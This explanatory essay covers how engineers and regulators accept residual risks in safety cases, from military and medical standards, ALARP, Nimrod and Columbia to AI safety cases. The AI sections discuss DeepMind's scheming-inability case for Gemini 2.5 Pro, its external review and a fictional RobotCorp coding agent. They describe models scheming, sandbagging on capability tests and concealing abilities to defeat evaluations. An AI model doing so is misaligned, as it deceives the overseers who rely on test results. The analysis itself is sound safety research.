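|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A separate Defense Department instruction specifies who may accept each level of risk. In the January 2015 version, which NDIA (2015) quotes, a program manager can accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to a program executive officer, who is more senior, and high risks go to the component acquisition executive, the head of purchasing for a service such as the Army. According to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, the standard also requires the users' representative to formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

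A controller failure that could kill someone would count as catastrophic. ("Negligible" in the matrix describes the harm, whereas in Assurance 2.0 it describes the risk.) Even if the company showed that such a failure was improbable, the risk would be medium, and a manager would have to sign for it. If the failure were remote, the risk would be serious, and the decision would go to a more senior official and need the users' agreement. A program manager in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer "improbable", so someone else should check that choice.

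An earlier edition of the standard used the term "residual mishap risk" for the risk that remained after all the measures against a hazard. According to NDIA, the current edition dropped the term because the department had decided in March 2007 that someone must accept a risk before any people or equipment are exposed to it. For the controller, this rule would protect the test drivers. If the company accepted only the risk that remained in the finished design, the drivers would already have spent months exposed to a larger risk that nobody had accepted.

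### Accepting the total

Officials who accept hazards one at a time may never see how much risk the whole system carries. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* therefore requires managers at the appropriate level to review both the individual risks and their total before anyone authorises the safety case report.

Under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, the manufacturer sets criteria for acceptable risk in advance and judges each remaining risk against them. After putting all safety measures in place, it separately evaluates the overall residual risk and weighs this against the benefits of using the device as intended. If the overall risk is acceptable, the manufacturer must tell users about the significant risks that remain. Otherwise, it can add further measures or change the device or its intended use.

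Evaluating the risks together can reveal problems that evaluating each one separately misses. Suppose an infusion pump has a quiet alarm and a battery that sometimes runs down sooner than its display indicates. Each risk might be acceptable on its own if nurses who miss one warning normally notice the other, but a nurse may notice neither when the battery dies. Adding two separately estimated risks wouldn't reveal this.

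Weighing benefits against risks makes sense for a patient, who both bears the risk of a treatment and gains from it. A device that harms one patient in 1,000 may be acceptable if it treats a fatal disease but not if it removes wrinkles. The comparison is harder for the controller, because the driver gets much of the benefit while pedestrians share the risk.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer can't meet this duty merely by keeping risk below a threshold. Engineers usually describe the duty as reducing risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP.

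The test comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of a mine roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may refuse a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Under the 1974 Act, a prosecuted employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

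Suppose this test applies to the vehicle company, whose customers make 100 million trips a year. The following figures are invented. The vehicles stay in use for 15 years, one in every 100 failures to brake kills someone, and the company values preventing a death at £2 million. The law sets no fixed multiple for gross disproportion, so suppose a cost is grossly disproportionate if it exceeds three times the benefit.

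| | Second sensor failure | 60 dismissed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Risk per trip | 3 in 100 million | 3 in 10 million |
| Expected failures to brake per year | 3 | 30 |
| Expected deaths in 15 years | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Benefit of removing the risk | £0.9 million | £9 million |
| Most the company must spend | £2.7 million | £27 million |

The risk from a second sensor failure is far below the company's threshold. The company would still have to install a £200,000 software update if the update could remove most of that risk by stopping the vehicle safely after the first failure. But it could refuse to add a fourth sensor to each of its 100,000 vehicles, because at £50 per vehicle that would cost £5 million.

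The company has a weaker case for accepting the alarms. It recorded that it rejected a better analysis tool as too expensive. With these figures, it could justify that only if the tool cost more than £27 million, which seems unlikely for a program with 60 alarms. The company might reply that drivers hear a warning and can brake, but it would need evidence of how many deaths this prevents.

The doubt about the alarms is a gap in confidence rather than a known flaw. Some safety engineers also apply the ALARP test to such gaps, by asking whether it would be reasonably practicable to get better evidence. The tool is worth buying because it has a 3% chance of finding an error that could stop the software about 1,000 times a year. It will probably find nothing, and the company will then have paid for knowledge without making any vehicle safer, but the company has to decide before it knows the result.

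This extension adds some rigor to the definition of a residual doubt, which includes doubts that people "have chosen not to" remove. It also lets the company stop collecting evidence when more would cost too much. Its weakness is that the value of the evidence depends on how likely the doubt is to be correct, and the company may know less about that likelihood than about any other figure.

The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* requires projects to record each such decision in the log, with its date and reasons, and to justify each accepted hazard as ALARP.

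### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. The fire destroyed the aircraft, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had worked on the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2004. According to the inquiry's executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, it left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups may overlap, so the figures don't show that 70% of the hazards were unfinished.

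Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said that the hazard that destroyed the aircraft was among those nobody had properly dealt with. The safety case had therefore recorded the weakness in some form, but the assessment was inadequate because it didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

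It is doubtful whether anyone really accepted the risk. People signed off the supposedly complete case during a slide presentation, but approving a whole document is not the same as deciding to accept a particular hazard, especially when work on that hazard is unfinished. In Assurance 2.0, an open hazard of this kind is an unresolved defeater, so the claim that the aircraft was safe would have been unsupported.

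A later review was unlikely to correct this. Haddon-Cave reports that none of the people who operated and maintained the aircraft at its home base, RAF Kinloss, had helped to write the case, and very few knew it existed. In the executive summary, he blames a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. But the aircraft also had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which was a warning.

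The day after the inquiry published its report, BAE Systems issued its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), accepting full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

### Waivers and foam on the Space Shuttle

NASA had a far more elaborate system for accepting risks on the Space Shuttle. If a critical part did not meet a requirement and NASA couldn't redesign or replace it, the programme could grant a waiver. After the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, killing its crew of seven, investigators examined these waivers.

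The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counts 5,396 hazards on NASA's list of critical items. For 4,222 of them, a failure would mean the loss of the shuttle and its crew. NASA had waivers for 3,233 of those, or about three-quarters, and had left more than 36% of the waivers (over 1,160) unreviewed for ten years.

These weaknesses were recorded but poorly assessed. The Board quotes a 1988 study that found that NASA lacked consistent criteria for granting waivers and that its justifications favoured showing that the design was safe. No office in the programme's management was responsible for combining the risks of the shuttle's separate systems.

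The foam that doomed Columbia followed a different route to acceptance. The shuttle's external fuel tank had a layer of insulating foam, and the design requirements forbade the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew. Foam came off on most flights anyway. Some of the largest pieces came from the left "bipod ramp", a hand-shaped piece of foam near the point where the shuttle was attached to the tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how NASA responded to these losses:

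| Launch | Foam lost from the left ramp | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | NASA repaired the shuttle's heat shield and closed the problem; its flight papers mentioned no correction of the cause |
| June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | One office called the damage an "accepted flight risk"; another said that foam loss was not a safety issue |
| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Managers asked for an explanation but let two more missions fly before it was due |
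| January 2003 | The piece that struck Columbia's wing | NASA opened a formal investigation of the foam loss after the launch |

NASA defined an "accepted risk" as a threat that was "known and understood", could not be completely eliminated, and resulted from circumstances unlikely to recur. In October 2002, managers agreed to keep flying and called the foam an accepted risk, although it failed to meet at least two of these conditions. Engineers were still unsure why the foam came off, and it had come off repeatedly.

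They had also received a misleading estimate from NASA's safety office, which put the chance that the next flight would lose no foam from that area at 99%. The office counted only the 61 flights since the last loss it knew about, and it treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to lose foam, although no one had ever seen the right one do so. The estimate presumably came from assuming one loss among 122 ramps, or 0.8%. When the Board reviewed all the usable images, it found losses from the left ramp on seven of 72 flights, or about 10%. At that rate, there was a 19% chance of at least one more loss on the two missions that managers allowed to fly.

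It is less clear whether the right people accepted the risk. NASA's head of safety examined the decision in October 2002, so it was not left entirely to the programme. But the programme's managers, who were also responsible for the schedule, controlled much of the engineering and safety work. In two US Navy submarine programmes the Board studied, a separate technical authority owns the safety requirements, and programme managers can't relax them without its approval. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, told reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", according to the journalist Graham Warwick.

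NASA had a process for revising a hazard analysis after a design change but not after an unexpected event. Nobody updated the report that had classed the debris as an accepted risk. The deadline for explaining the October 2002 foam loss slipped until after Columbia's flight, and the papers for that flight's readiness review did not discuss the loss.

Once Columbia was in orbit, managers refused the engineers' request for images of the damage. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, but they lacked the images that could have shown it. The Board recalls that before the Challenger accident, NASA had also required a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe.

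NASA could have gathered more evidence about the foam before the accident. In tests afterwards, foam made a hole of up to 16 by 17 inches in the type of wing panel that it had struck, according to findings published by Spaceflight Now. Under ALARP, NASA would have had to explain why it had not run such tests earlier.

### Conditions for a sound acceptance

A named person should sign for each residual doubt and should have the authority to refuse. A manager who can't order a better analysis tool or delay the sale of the vehicles has no real alternative to accepting the dismissed alarms. The person who signs should also not be the doubt's owner, who may have reasons to keep the record short. Haddon-Cave recommended that the military regulator own a single, concise case for each type of aircraft, so that everyone would know who was responsible.

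The acceptance should have an expiry date, after which the doubt should become an open defeater again unless someone has renewed the acceptance. If each of NASA's waivers had lasted two years, NASA would have had to renew six or seven every working day. That workload might have encouraged NASA to remove some of the underlying problems, but it might equally have led to hasty renewals, which is a reason to limit the number of exceptions as well as their duration.

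An expiry date would have come too late in the foam case, because Columbia launched only about three months after the foam loss in October 2002. Certain events should therefore reopen the decision at once. The US military standard, as quoted by AcqNotes, requires officials to accept a risk again if accident reports or users' experience show that it is higher or lower than they thought. The company's record of the dismissed alarms already lists such events, and any one of them should suspend the acceptance until the acceptor decides again.

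Someone outside the project should review the substance of the decision. Haddon-Cave complains that audits of military safety cases tended to check the process instead. The Board points to the Aerospace Corporation, an independent body that verifies US Air Force rockets before launch, and reports a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this review and 14.6% for commercial ones. The rockets and their operators may also have differed in other ways.

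The people who bear the risk should know about it, partly out of fairness and partly because they may have information that the acceptor needs. Haddon-Cave quotes a senior air force commander who observed that air and ground crews know most about how their aircraft are operated and have the greatest personal interest in safety. The company can tell drivers what to do when a sensor fails, and drivers can decide not to buy the vehicle. Pedestrians have no such choice, so a regulator has to decide for them. Publishing the list of accepted doubts would let others question that decision.

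### Does writing it down make a danger look settled?

A written exception can make people less careful. Haddon-Cave warns that safety cases can become a "comfort blanket" and says they had given people in the armed forces a false sense of security. In the more specific case of the Shuttle, the Board concludes that the October 2002 decision gave managers a way to treat the strike on Columbia as a maintenance problem. The earlier acceptance thus affected their response to an emergency it had never covered.

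These examples come from inquiries into disasters, and there are no inquiries into cases where a written exception led an engineer to fix something in time, so it is hard to say how often records do harm. But investigators could count NASA's neglected waivers only because NASA had written them down. And if the company deleted its entry about the dismissed alarms, any real error among them would still be in the program, and the next engineer wouldn't know where to look.

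The wording of a record can make it less reassuring. Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York, that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe, and should indicate where more work is needed. He also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". A new name probably matters less than what happens when an acceptance expires. If an entry allows the company to sell the controller only until 1 March, it is hard to mistake the problem for a solved one. But the company needs someone who will enforce the date even when the vehicles are selling well.

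## Residual doubts in safety cases for AI models

The vehicle company can put figures on most of its doubts because engineers designed the controller and know what each part should do. Developers don't design the inner workings of a large AI model this way. They train it by adjusting billions of numerical settings until its answers are good enough, and they can't tell from those settings how it will behave in a new situation. Engineers call such a system a black box because they can observe its inputs and outputs but can't explain what happens in between.

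### What tests of a black box can support

Most evidence about the safety of AI models comes from tests of their behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that, for a black-box model, such tests can't by themselves give enough assurance for a decision that could lead to severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets out the argument that such decisions typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by black-box testing alone, even for conventional systems. The testing would take too long, as the arithmetic for aircraft showed, and any doubt about the statistical assumptions is likely to be far larger than one in a billion.

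A much weaker target is also out of reach. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm in three months of use. By the same reasoning as for the glass monitor, this takes about 30,000 three-month periods without serious harm, or 7,500 years for a single copy. The developer could run thousands of copies at once, but they would share the same flaws, so their results would be far from independent.

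AI models add a difficulty that sensors don't have, because a test shows what a model did, while the safety claim is often about what it can do. A model may fail a test of a dangerous ability because it used a tool clumsily or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. A poor result therefore sets only a lower limit on the model's ability. The tests are also reliable for only a limited time, since a model that became good enough at concealment would defeat the tests meant to detect it.

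This makes high numerical confidence look unattainable, especially since Barrett and colleagues calculated that even a seven-part fragment of an AI safety case needs 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. But recording doubts is still useful without such confidence. Many doubts about an AI safety case concern the wording of its claims, the software around the model or the model's human overseers, and people can investigate these without understanding how the model works internally. The best evidence of how far this gets in practice comes from a case that outsiders have analysed critically.

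### Google DeepMind's argument

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. They argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities to cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that it had such aims. They didn't try to show that its aims were right, which would have been much harder.

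Their argument has two premises. The first is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its own situation and oversight and being able to use them. The second premise is that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both. In symbols, with H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness:

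H implies (S and A); not (S and A); therefore not H.

This argument is deductive. To support the first premise, Phuong and colleagues cited experts on situational awareness and compared the model with an employee. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging companies, so a model under similar oversight would have to be equally skilled to succeed at sabotage. To support the second premise, they ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and the model did poorly on most of them.

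They also listed defeaters of their own. A model may act faster than its overseers can respond, or have some other superhuman ability that makes stealth unnecessary. A company may oversee its models less strictly than its staff because oversight costs money. The tests may be too narrow, and the human results used for comparison were few and noisy.

### What the external reviewers found

Six reviewers then applied Assurance 2.0 to the case and published the results in April 2026. Each worked about one day a week for three months, for a total of about four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Bloomfield helped devise the review's methodology and write it up, so the review shows what the method can do with expert guidance, though some of the team had never worked on a safety case.

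The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their doubts. Their notes already included many of the problems that they later worked out in detail, and the more experienced reviewers noticed more. The detailed analysis omitted some early doubts, such as the worry that the case treats each ability as something a model either has or lacks. The structured method therefore didn't discover everything, but it was useful partly because it tied each doubt to a particular claim, so that DeepMind could answer it.

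The first problem was the top claim. The abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable", while the diagram of the argument uses the stronger "could not". The diagram also covers every kind of severe harm from a misaligned model, although most of the paper is about scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. It was also unclear where DeepMind would use the model, because "internal deployment" could mean DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

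The reviewers next looked for counterexamples to the first premise, which depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Ordinary controls failed to stop the update, even though nobody had hidden anything.

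The reviewers' other main example is weaker. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty software, but that is less than half their limit for severe harm. Both incidents were also mistakes rather than sabotage. DeepMind could exclude mistakes by narrowing its top claim to scheming, but it would still have to explain why controls that fail to stop mistakes would stop every schemer below top human level.

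For the second premise, the reviewers followed I. J. Good in asking whether the test results were more likely if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim, and two others counted weakly against it. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one task, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish its work without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests.

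The reviewers concluded that the results moderately support the claim that the model lacks these abilities in the tests, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks them in real use. The second claim has weaker support because DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself. In use, a model works with a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and these may supply some of what the model lacks. The reviewers gave their verdicts in words because any probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise worthwhile but its outputs "not directly useful".

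### Why the remaining doubts were not residual

The published review lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. The reviewers suggest responses to many of the defeaters. The table gives some examples.

| Defeater | Raised by | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| The top claim covers more than scheming | Reviewers | Narrow the claim, or argue separately about the other kinds of harm |
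| A model may have more opportunities for harm than an employee | DeepMind | Assume that less stealth is enough, or make a stronger case for the oversight |
| Cost may lead the company to weaken oversight | DeepMind | Limit the claim to places with specified oversight |
| The stealth tests may not resemble real work | DeepMind | Add tests, or explain why failing these ones is informative |
| The tests mostly leave out the scaffold | Reviewers | Test the whole system, or limit the claim to the model alone |

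Each response repairs the argument, adds evidence or weakens the claim instead of accepting the doubt as it stands. DeepMind, however, described its defeaters as important and still expected its case to hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable, and objected that it had neither quantified those risks nor explained why anyone should accept them. Under Assurance 2.0, the doubts are therefore open defeaters and the top claim is unsupported.

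That verdict may be too harsh on DeepMind's paper. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make one or had meant it as research. The public document describing Gemini 2.5 Pro does cite the case. If it was meant as research, listing open doubts is appropriate, and "unsupported" is a fair description of unfinished work. The reviewers also say the gaps reflect the state of the field, and they praise DeepMind for stating its argument openly.

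Sandbagging looks like the hardest of these doubts to make residual. With harm starting at $1 billion, the chance that the model hid its abilities would have to be very small, and the reviewers found no argument for ruling sandbagging out and no measures against it. DeepMind would have little reason to accept the doubt about the noisy human results, because it could test more people at modest cost.

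The reviewers also recommend that the company, rather than named employees, appear as the author of any safety case that supports a deployment decision. They want people to be able to criticise a case without criticising a colleague, and the company takes responsibility for the release. A named person can still accept each doubt, because writing a case and accepting its risks are separate jobs.

### A coding agent at a robot company

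*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines what a customer could do with DeepMind's case. It uses the example of a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software with some independence.

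The team found that RobotCorp couldn't rely on DeepMind's case. The case assumes oversight inside Google, which customers who buy the model don't get. The earlier reviewers had assumed a limit for severe harm of $1 billion, 100 times the $10 million that RobotCorp considers unacceptable. Many of the defeaters were also still open. The team recommends that AI developers supply a safety case for the model as a component and state the conditions under which the case holds, as suppliers in the railway and car industries already do.

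RobotCorp's own top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. The case divides this chance among three sources of harm:

| Source of harm | Highest allowed chance |
|---|---|
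| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

The safety case assigns any harm with several causes to the branch for its main cause, so that each harm is counted once. Counting a harm twice would be acceptable, because the sum would still be an upper limit. Leaving a harm out of every branch, on the assumption that another branch covers it, would be more serious. The team acknowledges that it hasn't tested its rule on harms with several causes.

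The numbers also depend on separate safety cases for malice and mistakes, which are outside the project and which nobody has written. No argument yet shows that these risks stay within their three-quarters of the permitted total. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' software or through RobotCorp's other systems, such as finance. The claim about the robots' software already uses the full 1 in 40,000 allowed for scheming, which leaves nothing for the other systems.

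The 1 in 10,000 target has no derivation, so the team can't yet use it to settle which doubts are acceptable. The team lists the missing derivation as an open defeater of moderate severity. The method also asks decision-makers to record what they don't understand and whether their decision depends on it. The team member who tried this for the decision itself wrote that they didn't understand the derivation of the target at all, and that the decision depended on it.

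The team's table contains 18 defeaters. Eleven concern the agent's supposed lack of ability, four concern the controls around it and three concern the structure of the case. The team marks only one as superseded, an objection to an assumption it had since withdrawn. One of the others is that using the agent for a long time may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. The team rates this doubt as high in severity and says that more evidence or better arguments can't resolve it. Such a doubt can't be residual, so RobotCorp would have to change the system, the claim or the decision.

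Barrett and colleagues found that they could not make a case for deploying the AI agent as first planned, so they asked instead whether to keep paying for controls and evidence that might justify deployment later. They did not assess residual doubts because the case was too immature. The imaginary company in their example therefore accepted no residual doubts, which is how the method should work when important defeaters are unresolved.

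The team also made the argument depend less on the model and more on checks of the agent's code and physical limits in the robots that no software can override. If a robot's motors are too weak to injure anyone, RobotCorp doesn't need to know why a faulty program made an arm swing. Engineers can test a motor as thoroughly as the vehicle company tests its sensors, and the doubts about it are of a familiar kind. This is probably the most promising way to apply residual doubts to systems that nobody fully understands, but it is still only a plan. The team still has to gather all the evidence for the new controls.

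Limiting the harm works only if engineers can say where it would occur. The same team sketched how its method would apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AI far more capable than humans, built with current techniques, would wipe out humanity. Such a system doesn't exist, has no predecessors and might act anywhere. The team could write out the book's argument as claims and look for defeaters. But it suspected that nobody could dismiss all the significant ones, which would probably make it impossible to assess the residual doubts.

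### How developers word the remaining risk

The two cases above differ in their doubts, their thresholds and who accepted the doubts. A reader needs to find all three to tell whether a developer has accepted a risk properly.

| | DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro | The RobotCorp case |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the claim | "Almost certainly incapable" in the abstract; "could not" in the diagram | Less than 1 in 10,000 over three months |
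| Doubts | Listed by DeepMind, without an estimate of their risk | Listed with a status and severity |
| Threshold | Severe harm, undefined | A defined harm and a probability, the latter without a derivation |
| Acceptance | Unclear whether the case supported a deployment decision | The head of product development decides only on further investment |

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the newer Claude Opus 5.5. The change suggests that the company sees more risk in the newer model. But the labels don't show which doubts they are based on or how much higher the risk could rise before the company would hold a model back.

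An outside opinion makes such a label more credible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, including the one on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which it reviewed in March 2026. The reviewers of DeepMind's case consider METR's reviews the closest work to their own, and note that they had only limited contact with the developer. METR's agreement does not count as acceptance, however, because Anthropic still decides whether to release the model.

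DeepMind's reviewers would ask developers to report, among other things, the weakest parts of the argument, the evidence that would overturn the conclusion, a quantified assessment of the risk from each unresolved defeater and the reasons for accepting that risk. If some of this has to stay secret, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role and show it to trusted reviewers. The request for numbers may be too demanding, since the reviewers themselves found it hard to produce credible probabilities when they tried to weigh the test results. A reasoned upper limit on the risk, or an admission that nobody can give one, would be more useful than an invented figure.

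### Duties under EU law

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, limits residual risk in high-risk AI systems, such as those companies use to select job applicants. Providers must run a risk management process throughout a system's life and review it regularly. Their measures must ensure that "the relevant residual risk associated with each hazard", as well as the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable".

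Article 9 requires providers to consider the overall residual risk as well as each individual one, as the standard for medical devices does. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those they can't eliminate, and give users the information they need. As worded, "technically feasible" is stricter than Britain's "reasonably practicable", because it doesn't mention cost. But Article 9 sets no figure for an acceptable risk and doesn't specify who in the company judges whether a risk is acceptable.

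These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules.

Models such as Gemini and Claude come under different provisions, for general-purpose AI. Developers of the most capable of these models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could affect society on a large scale, since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. On remaining risk, a developer that signs its safety chapter commits to:

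- define measurable levels of risk in advance, and criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable;
- include a safety margin for uncertainty about the risks, the assessment and the safeguards;
- go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable;
- justify that judgement in a report to the EU's AI Office, describe how it made the decision, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

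The Code comes closer than Article 9 to what Assurance 2.0 requires, because it calls for a threshold, a justification and something like the "reopen if" entry in the record of the dismissed alarms. But it applies these to risks rather than to individual doubts. A developer could judge the risk of cyberattacks acceptable, with a suitable margin, without recording that nine of its eleven tests measured the same thing. The safety margin is supposed to cover such weaknesses, but nobody can tell whether it is wide enough without knowing what they are.

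### How quickly an accepted doubt expires

The vehicle company can keep its controller unchanged for years, but AI developers replace or update their models within months and try to make each one more capable. DeepMind expected its case to cover the "immediate successors" of the tested models within four months. The reviewers found this limit too informal because DeepMind hadn't tied it to anything measurable.

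They also noted that a case based on inability holds only as long as the model lacks certain abilities, some of which would make it more useful. For example, a model that understands its situation and plans well is a better assistant. The company's product teams are therefore working to remove the condition that its safety case depends on.

RobotCorp's case deals with this by combining an expiry date with a trigger for re-evaluation. The claim lasts three months and applies to a stated model version, scaffold and set of agent permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can propose code for the company's products but can't add it until it passes a new evaluation. If the supplier updated the model every month, the trigger would matter more than the date, because RobotCorp would have to repeat the evaluation several times before the three months were up.

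Only some doubts need to be reopened when the model is updated. A doubt about the model's stealth is one of them, because results for the old version are weak evidence about the new one. But an update gives no reason to reopen a doubt about whether a robot's motor limit might wear out, since that doesn't depend on the model. If each record names the parts of the system that the doubt depends on, the company can reopen only the doubts that an update affects. Otherwise, frequent updates would lead either to constant reviews or to routine renewals that nobody reads.

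A review trigger based on configuration can miss gradual change. One team member in the RobotCorp project pointed out that the agent might become more effective as it accumulated context about the company's code and reviewers, even if nobody changed its version, scaffold or permissions. The acceptance of the residual doubt would still look valid, so the company would need to measure the agent's performance regularly as well as check its settings.

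Anyone who accepts a doubt about the agent for three months is also accepting a risk that may last as long as the robots containing its code. If RobotCorp withdraws the agent, the code it has already written stays in robots that customers have bought. The case provides for an audit of those products and a recall if they fail it, but the team concedes that some faulty code could get past both and counts this as a remaining risk.

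The Code of Practice normally requires developers to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if they have reason to think that the justification no longer holds. This interval is longer than DeepMind's four months and RobotCorp's three. For a fast-changing model, the protection therefore comes mainly from the duty to react to changes, which works only if the developer notices them.

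In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli (who helped to propose dynamic safety cases) and Morgan (2026) object to writing a safety case for a single moment. They say that most safety cases for advanced AI argue only that a finished model is safe to release because its developers tested it and found no serious problem. In other industries, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is taken out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument.

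This matters for residual doubts because some are much easier to remove early. Suppose a developer worries that its model could help someone make a chemical weapon. Feakins and colleagues mention changes to training that would limit such abilities. A developer who considers the doubt before training can make those changes. One who first considers it just before release may find that retraining would take months and decide to accept the doubt instead. The record would then correctly show that removing the doubt was impractical, but not that it would have been much easier before training.
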